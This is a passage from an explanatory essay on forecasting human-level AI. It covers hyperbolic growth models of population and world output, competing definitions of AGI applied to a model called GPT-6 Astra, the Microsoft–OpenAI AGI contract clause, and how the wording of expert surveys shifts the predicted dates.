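The historical data did not fix the date very firmly either. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the curve, points out that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. Yakovenko's more recent *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, which uses data up to 2023, finds that population growth became hyperbolic around 1700, with a singularity in 2030. A curve with that singularity can fit only the earlier part of the period, because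 a simple hyperbola that passed through 8 billion in 2023 and became infinite in 2030 would have stood at 4 billion in 2016, and the world had passed 4 billion decades earlier.

### Why population growth sped up for so long

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers an economic explanation for the hyperbola. Technology is nonrival, so one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. One farmer can copy another's plough without taking it away. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from each invention. Kremer combines this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until the available technology can support no more people.

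If the population doubles, there are twice as many potential inventors, so technology improves at twice the percentage rate. Population keeps pace with technology, so it also grows at twice the percentage rate. This is the equation dx/dt = kx² again, derived from a claim about how people behave.

Kremer tested the idea on a population series that covers a million years. According to a summary hosted by Equitable Growth, his figures run from perhaps 125,000 people in one million BC to 4 million by 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 2.5 billion in 1950. He compared the growth rate between successive dates with population size and found that the two were roughly proportional until 1950. Exact proportionality would give a B of 1, and Roodman reports that one of Kremer's estimates, from data up to 1960, was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

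The ancient figures are weak evidence on their own. Roodman warns that the published estimates are not independent, since authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. One database he uses gives an uncertainty of 75 percent either way for the year 1. Kremer's other test therefore matters more than the smooth curve. He found that, among societies with no possibility of technological contact with each other, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth, as his mechanism predicts. This test does not depend on fitting a single line through world history.

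The Malthusian link between output and population failed in the twentieth century. Technology kept improving, but people no longer used the gains to raise more children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that in models where new ideas become harder to find, even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, so it is no surprise that growth has not sped up since 1880. If extra output again led to extra people, growth could become faster than exponential.

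Machines that did research could restore this loop without any change in birth rates, because their owners could spend the extra output on building more of them. The loop's strength would depend on the returns to AI research.

### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. His preferred dataset starts in 10,000 BCE, when nobody recorded output, so he multiplied population estimates by an assumed subsistence income of $400 per person per year. The early part of the series is mostly population data expressed in dollars, so its acceleration does not add independent evidence to Kremer's.

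Roodman differs from earlier authors more in his method than in his data. Most of them drew a curve through the historical points. He treats the growth rate at each moment as the sum of a part that rises with output, a constant that allows for depreciation, and a random shock, so a plague or a late invention can shift everything that follows. Real history is then one of many paths that the same rules could have produced. He searched for the parameter values that made the observed path most likely, then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the start of the data and another 10,000 from 2019.

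His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most real observations fall close to the middle of the simulated range. In simulations starting from 2019, output almost always becomes infinite, and the median date is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That near-certainty holds only inside the model, which assumes that the same rules apply forever. The standard error doesn't cover the possibility that they change. The choice of data also affects the date:

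- Different starting points and spacings of the output data put the median between 2041 and 2060.
- With population alone, it moves to 2175.
- An alternative output series by the economist Brad DeLong, cut off at the year 2000, gives 2022, which passed without infinite output.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* puts the result in a more usable form, reporting a 50 percent chance under the model that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. Roodman contrasts his projection with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

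Recent history fits the conventional view better. If B is 0.55, each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by nearly half. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but growth remained fairly steady. Roodman also found a mismatch over a longer period. Growth was high compared with the model's predictions during the industrial revolution, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further towards the low end of the predicted range.

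Roodman does not expect infinite output, which he says would conflict with the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. To illustrate this, he ran a simulation with natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output began to explode, resources collapsed, and output fell to zero.

The historical record does not require a hyperbola. Roodman describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson that fits two million years of output with a sum of several exponentials. Each grows at its own constant rate, and the faster ones start so small that they have little effect on the total until much later, when they dominate it. Hanson suggests that in the next such phase the economy may double within days. That would be a far bigger break than any in recent history, but a sum of a few exponentials remains finite at every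 date.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asks what economic statistics should already look like if a singularity were close, rather than extending a historical curve. By "singularity" he means a boundary after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply.

In his model, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour. If it is above 1, cheap computing can take over more and more of the work, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the work that computers cannot do becomes a bottleneck, and adding more computers helps less and less.

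*Overcoming Bias' Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes one of the simulations. Labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital's share of total income gradually rises, and economic growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

In this economic singularity, output grows ever faster but stays finite at every date, so it is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Once capital does nearly all the work, and if people keep reinvesting a fixed share of output, the growth rate itself rises by roughly 10 percent a year, and output follows a double exponential curve.

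Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. Four failed because the data showed the opposite of what the model predicted. For example, productivity growth should speed up as the singularity approaches, but it was slowing down, according to a summary of his findings in the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* The model also implies that capital's share of income should move towards 100 percent. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the post interprets as not before 2100.

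These are reasonable tests for a gradual takeover by computers because, under the model, signs of one should appear early in the statistics. They would give much less warning of a machine that suddenly became able to do work no earlier machine could do. The published version of the study dates from 2021, so its data predate today's frontier models. The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way at the time, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

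### Does Kurzweil need a special moment?

A common objection to Kurzweil is that exponential curves have no special moment, so they cannot contain a singularity in 2045 or any other year. This is mathematically correct. Kurzweil also claims that the rate of exponential growth itself increases, but a double exponential has no mathematical singularity either.

But a curve with no special point can still cross a line that matters. If someone's savings grow by 7 percent a year, nothing unusual happens to the curve on the day they can afford a house. That day is special because of the price of the house. In the same way, machines could improve along a smooth curve and reach human ability on a particular date. To defend such a date, Kurzweil needs evidence from outside the curve about how much computing and what software a human-level mind requires.

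One reply to the objection is that "singularity" is a metaphor for speed. This fits Kurzweil's definition, which refers to rapid change that transforms human life. Whether an exponential ever becomes too fast depends on how people experience change. Something that grows by 7 percent a year doubles about every ten years, so it grows by the same percentage in the tenth decade as in the first but adds 512 times as much. If people adjust to each new level and notice only percentage changes, the growth will never become too fast for them. It eventually will if they can absorb only a fixed amount of novelty each year, and the date will depend on that limit.

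Another reply is that "singularity" is a metaphor for unpredictability. But exponentials are among the easiest curves to extrapolate, so the unpredictability has to come from some further claim, such as Vinge's that minds above the human level would make our models useless.

Roodman quotes a better version of the metaphor from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities are not present in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading, the infinity marks a date by which the formula must have stopped working. The population forecast is a fair test of the idea, since its date has passed. A change of regime did come, but about sixty years before that date, and it slowed growth. From a curve that heads towards infinity, a forecaster can therefore infer that the present pattern will end before a certain date, but not how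 long before, or whether growth will then speed up, slow down or collapse.

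## What would a machine have to do to count as AGI?

Predicting a date for human-level AI from a growth curve requires first deciding what a machine must do to reach that level. Researchers and companies have proposed several tests that differ on which people the machine has to match, which tasks count and whether it needs a body.

### How the term changed

Mark Gubrud first used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, keeps the words "industrial or military" when it quotes this definition. Burnell and colleagues omit them, which removes the only sign that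 the definition came from a discussion of security.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. According to Burnell and colleagues, he coined it for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007 under that title. The book describes AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created.

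Unlike Gubrud's definition, the book's definition doesn't mention humans. A machine could meet it while being less capable than most adults, if it could handle unfamiliar problems. Goertzel still holds that "the human level is an arbitrary point", as he told Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people have since come to use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or ask whether the machine is conscious. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman though narrow, but the first large language models were general even though they could barely write. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig therefore argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

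### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans, but the natural comparison is with the people who do each job now. It doesn't exclude physical work either, and much paid work is physical, including cooking, building and nursing.

The hardest word to apply is "most", because it could refer to the value of the work or the number of jobs. Suppose an economy has ten office workers who each earn $100,000 and twenty cleaners who each earn $30,000. A machine that outperforms all the office workers but cannot clean covers 62.5 percent of the wages but only a third of the jobs, so it would be AGI only if "most" refers to the value of the work.

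OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. According to the blog enlightenedspectator, Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor economic value. In July 2024 the company shared an internal scale of five levels, starting with chatbots, then reasoners, agents and innovators. These descriptions set different standards, because a system could be smarter than most people in conversation without being able to do most jobs.

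### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

*Emerging* systems, at the bottom of the performance axis, roughly match an unskilled person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* places *Competent* systems at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, *Expert* at the 90th and *Virtuoso* at the 99th, while a *Superhuman* system outperforms everyone. The same level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. The Go program AlphaGo counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI, and the researchers rated the leading chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI.

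In the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical abilities make a system more general, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they are not required.

For example, suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks. It reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 40 tasks and the 60th on another 20, but falls below the median on the other 40. Because it is at or above the median on 60 tasks, it is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half. If "most" means at least 80 tasks, it is only an Emerging AGI, despite reaching the 99th percentile on 40 of them.

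*Defining AI Agents* reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think the scale is too crude because it divides systems only into narrow and general. They propose five grades of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. These grades would help describe a system that has mastered 60 of 100 tasks, but someone would still have to decide which grade counts as AGI.

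The percentiles also don't measure how often or how badly a system fails. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes a 2022 definition in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus required reliability comparable to that of human intelligence. A system that writes better contracts than most lawyers but invents a clause in one of every fifty might pass on average quality and still fail Marcus's requirement.

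### Chollet's learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. He considers skill a product of intelligence, and rejects measuring intelligence by performance because a developer with unlimited data can produce high skill at almost any task without making a system that can handle anything new.

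*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes Chollet's measure of intelligence in simple terms as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn an unfamiliar board game to the same standard. If one needs 100 practice games and the other needs 10 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, even though they now play equally well.

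*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) gives a good reason to care about this difference. Nobody considers an adult unintelligent for failing to answer questions about a subject they have never encountered. But a benchmark score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to similar material in training, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

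Chollet wanted to compare general AI with humans when both start from similar basic knowledge. His ARC-AGI benchmarks do this with puzzles that people find easy and that require no physical work. In the original format, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private problems, and frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI puzzles have since risen steeply.

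A high ARC-AGI score is still only indirect evidence of efficiency. Calculating the ratio for a frontier model would require knowing what was in its training data, which developers generally do not publish. The definition also describes a scale with no obvious point at which AGI begins. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. This seems right, since someone who learns quickly but forgets everything by the next day would lack something that most people include in intelligence.

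### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and each of these into narrower ones.

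The test has ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total. Graders give a system points for each narrow ability it demonstrates, and 100 percent means AGI. The ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, are two for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding other people's beliefs, one for planning and one for inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback. In one sample question, a shopper carries a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside to the till, and the system has to say whether the shopper is likely to know about the mould.

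The researchers graded OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10 percent each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
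| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. GPT-4 had scored zero on sight and hearing, which accounted for a third of GPT-5's improvement. Neither model could store new long-term memories, such as a grocery list from earlier in the day or a correction it should keep applying.

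Users may not notice this weakness because developers work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a model with a large working memory can reread an entire set of documents each time instead of remembering them. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one becomes too expensive and unreliable for work that builds on weeks of experience.

The total depends partly on the weights. If memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 51. The researchers accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 percent and still be badly impaired if all ten missing points were for memory storage, so they recommend publishing all ten results.

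The human standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the test. Many graduates would presumably lose points somewhere. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Their proposal includes a sample of adults, which would show how many people reach the standard.

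Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six broad abilities that are in the underlying psychological model but not in the test. The model includes smell, touch and control of movement, so a perfect score on the test would not show that a machine could cook a meal.

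### Hassabis's Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026) describes Hassabis's proposed test for AGI in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

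The cutoff date is meant to prevent the system from repeating an answer it has read. It does this more thoroughly than most benchmarks do, provided that no later physics slips into the training data. The task requires no physical work, since Einstein's achievement was theoretical.

The test is a poor fit for Hassabis's own definition, though. Almost no human could pass it, so a machine could fail and still have the normal range of human abilities. A system built for theoretical physics might pass by deriving the equations, yet be unable to follow a conversation. A method that works well on modern data might also do badly because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from. The test is better suited to the narrower question of whether a machine can make a major scientific discovery that nobody has explained to it.

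### GPT-6 Astra under each test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, according to Musser, claimed that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with it. The five tests do not all give the same answer on whether it is AGI.

Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition of AGI if physical jobs count, because a language model can't do the work of a plumber or a nurse. If only desk work counts, whether Astra qualifies depends on how much of that work it can do without supervision. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, but does it faster. This is evidence that Astra is a useful assistant, but not that it is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people.

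Google DeepMind's scale is the most favourable to Astra. If Astra can do much of an AI researcher's work to that researcher's satisfaction, it plausibly matches the median skilled adult on many cognitive tasks and so reaches the Competent level. But one user's experience cannot show that it does so on most tasks, and the scale also requires the ability to learn new skills.

Today's systems do less well by Chollet's measure. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. He would expect it to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. Today's systems are clearly less efficient than people if we count how much a model reads before it becomes skilled, but they look much better if we start measuring only after training, when the finished model is given a new puzzle.

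Astra would need full marks in all ten domains to count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. That would be surprising, because GPT-5 fell 43 points short and the best model on Google's benchmark of elementary questions still made mistakes in November 2026.

Astra cannot take the Einstein Test because its training data already includes general relativity. OpenAI would have to train a new model only on material that predates the theory, so the test would evaluate OpenAI's training methods rather than Astra itself.

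| Test | People compared | Tasks that count | Physical work | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unspecified, presumably those who do the job now | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded | No if physical jobs count, otherwise unproven |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Skilled adults, from the median upwards | Most of a wide range of cognitive tasks | Optional | Plausibly a Competent AGI |
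| Chollet's efficiency | Humans with similar basic knowledge | Unfamiliar tasks, relative to experience | None in ARC-AGI | No if training counts as experience |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult who masters every domain | Tests of ten cognitive domains | Excluded | Probably no |
| Einstein Test | Einstein | One discovery in physics | None | Astra cannot take it |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar comparison, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a performance-based definition, but not under those based on levels, psychological tests or learning efficiency. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from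 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may be out of date. But they differ because the definitions differ, and better models won't necessarily change that.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI arrived. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it.

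The charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. The companies had not published the agreement, so this account relies on documents OpenAI gave to investors.

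The test does not work as a definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow products such as the iPhone can also generate billions. A general system could also fail the test if competition kept its price close to its cost. But the test makes sense as a contract term, because accountants can estimate what it measures and it would have stopped OpenAI from cutting off Microsoft before OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay its investors in full.

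The companies changed the process in October 2025. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The consequences were now more limited:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
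- Its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure, would last until AGI.
- The two companies would continue to share revenue until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft also received a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, worth around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). So it would benefit as a shareholder if AGI made OpenAI more valuable, even if it lost some rights as a customer. The announcement gave no definition for the panel to use. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition was unchanged, again without explaining what it was.

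OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026, and both published the same terms (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but not an exclusive one. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

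The companies replaced a hard-to-verify threshold with dates and a payment cap, which are easy to check. This suggests that neither side considered the definition worth keeping as a basis for payments. It doesn't prove that AGI is impossible to define, since the companies also had commercial reasons to renegotiate. For example, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers.

### Can anyone define "human level"?

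One objection applies to all these tests, which is that "human level" has no fixed meaning. Angshul Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that people differ in ability, education and access to tools. He adds that even an agreed human baseline would not be a standard of generality, because humans fail at large calculations that any computer can do, and much of their skill is adapted to their environment and culture.

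Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of success, and a budget of resources such as time, computing power and tools. He proves that even a very small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI.

Suppose AGI requires success on 95 percent of the tasks in a test, and a system fails only at reading clocks. The system passes if clock reading makes up 4.9 percent of the test but fails if it makes up 5.1 percent. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces AGI without naming the test. But any test with a pass mark has borderline cases, and such tests are still useful.

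Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly for every possible system. This result has limited practical importance, because a regulator needs to judge only a few particular systems and can accept a small risk of error.

Aguilera Briones raises a different problem, that the rival tests measure different things. Profit, test performance and learning efficiency are separate quantities, like a car's price, top speed and fuel consumption, and more data about the car won't show which of those is the true measure of a good car. The word "intelligence" also expresses approval, so people who value different abilities may still disagree about what counts as intelligent even when they know all the facts.

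The usual reply is that a definition can be useful without capturing a word's true meaning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one. Legislators do something similar when they set the voting age at eighteen. They need only believe that the law needs a clear rule and that this one is reasonable, not that people become mature on their eighteenth birthday. A test of AGI can likewise specify the people, tasks and conditions that suit a particular purpose.

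This reply succeeds, and it fits Majumdar's argument, since he objects to claims that leave those details out. But it limits what a positive result shows. A machine that passes the ten-domain test has the abilities tested, but passing doesn't show that it can run a business or that an investor's rights should end. Whoever writes a stipulated test can also manipulate it. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who checks the result and who may change the rules. The $100 billion test would do badly on all four questions as a public standard, although it may have been adequate for its two signatories.

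For many purposes, a test of AGI is unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues list more specific thresholds that machines could reach before or after AGI, such as the ability to engineer a pandemic pathogen, attack critical infrastructure or carry out AI research without human input. A government worried about engineered pandemics should test for that ability directly, because a system could have it and still fall short of AGI, for instance by being unable to remember information from one day to the next.

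## What do expert surveys ask about, and how far does the wording move the date?

Most published dates for human-level AI come from asking experts. A survey question can define the term in only a sentence or two, in far less detail than the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. Small changes in wording can move the predicted dates a great deal, sometimes when they logically shouldn't.

### From human-level AI to HLMI

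Human-level AI (HLAI), the older name, never had an agreed definition. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested a practical one, the employment test. Machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. This standard is modest, since many human workers do their jobs no better than acceptably.

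Nilsson's test gives a percentage, but a survey that asks for a date needs a single threshold. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a survey in 2012 and 2013, deliberately avoiding the phrase "human-level". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016) defines HLMI as one that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

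The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, then a small specialty whose members were already trying to build general intelligence. The median among those 29 authors was 2050, so the choice of respondents could move the date by ten years even when everyone read the same definition.

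### Most professions or every task?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, kept the name HLMI but changed its meaning. Since its first survey, in 2016, it has defined HLMI as machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply" than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes that survey.

AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's in three ways. Machines have to be better than people instead of just as good, they have to cost less, and they have to do every task instead of most professions. The last difference is probably the biggest. If every kind of work were listed with the year in which machines will match people at it, Müller and Bostrom's HLMI would arrive at roughly the median year on the list, and AI Impacts' could not arrive before the final one. Machines that could do everything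 except repair old stone walls would have passed Müller and Bostrom's threshold long before, but they could not meet AI Impacts' until they could repair the walls too.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a definition between these two. It asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks came from a US database of occupations. Respondents could ignore the hardest tenth of these tasks, and they didn't have to consider price.

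This definition leaves out the hardest tasks, so it should have produced a clearly earlier date than AI Impacts' definition if respondents read definitions closely. It produced 2060, against 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Different people answered the two surveys, three years apart, so the comparison is imperfect, but there is little sign that leaving out the hardest tasks made a difference. Müller and Bostrom's looser wording did go with an earlier date, but so many of their respondents were AGI enthusiasts that it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the wording.

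### How AI Impacts gets its dates

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal to take its surveys. In 2016 it contacted authors from two conferences, and 352 of them, or 21 percent, responded. By 2023 it had expanded to six venues and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent. Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion.

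*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, reports the latest survey. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10 percent, and had 1,580 respondents left after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The results were also more than 18 months old when they appeared, so they don't reflect how researchers reacted to the frontier models of 2025 and 2026.

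Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to the three points, averages everyone's curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. This year is often called the median forecast, but it isn't the answer of the median respondent. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2040 and another gives it 10 percent, their average reaches 50 percent in 2040, although neither of them thinks the chance by then is 50 percent.

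These are the 50 percent dates from the four surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the expected wait had fallen by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. She gave the new date as 2059, which AI Impacts later revised to 2060 after small corrections. In the next survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved thirteen years earlier. AI Impacts had not changed the definition, so the shift reflects a change in what researchers expected.

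### Tasks and occupations

The last column of the table is harder to explain. In 2023 the 50 percent dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were 69 years apart, although the only obvious difference between the two definitions is that HLMI covers all tasks and full automation of labour covers all occupations.

An occupation seems to be made of tasks. An electrician, for example, reads plans, runs cables, tests circuits and explains faults to customers. A machine that did each of these better and more cheaply could do the electrician's job, unless the difficulty lay in combining them over a working day, and that is arguably a task too. So once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Consistent forecasts would put full automation at about the same date as HLMI, or earlier.

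AI Impacts put the two questions to different groups, so the gap doesn't show that any individual respondent was inconsistent. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. But both groups came from the same population, and similar gaps appeared in all four surveys, so chance is unlikely to explain differences that large.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. The HLMI question included the assumption that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption, and the full-automation question did not. Respondents who feared a war or a collapse might therefore have given later dates for full automation. This could explain part of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely and expected it to delay AI for generations.

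The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

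Some respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mainly mental, but their answers about which occupation would be automated last suggest that this wasn't the main reason for the difference in dates. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which often involves physical work, came third with 56. Many of the researchers seem to have expected their own kind of work to be automated last.

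Finally, respondents may have answered a question about adoption, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. It could take decades for every business to replace its staff even after suitable machines exist. There is some evidence that careful readers make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Large language models drafted most of the review, but human researchers checked the text and the error remained. Survey respondents, who were reading quickly and had no reason to check anything, could easily have made the same mistake.

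News reports usually quote the HLMI date. In her 2022 post, Grace acknowledged that this headline figure was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. A journalist who writes that researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2047 could use those answers to write 2116 instead, with much the same justification.

The same survey contains a smaller inconsistency. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize, three years after they expected machines to be better at every task. The two dates are strictly compatible, because a machine could be better than human mathematicians without solving problems that have defeated all of them. But it seems doubtful that respondents chose a date for HLMI by listing tasks and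 working out which one machines would master last.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varies the form of its questions about dates. It asks half of the respondents when the chance of HLMI will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half how likely HLMI is within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

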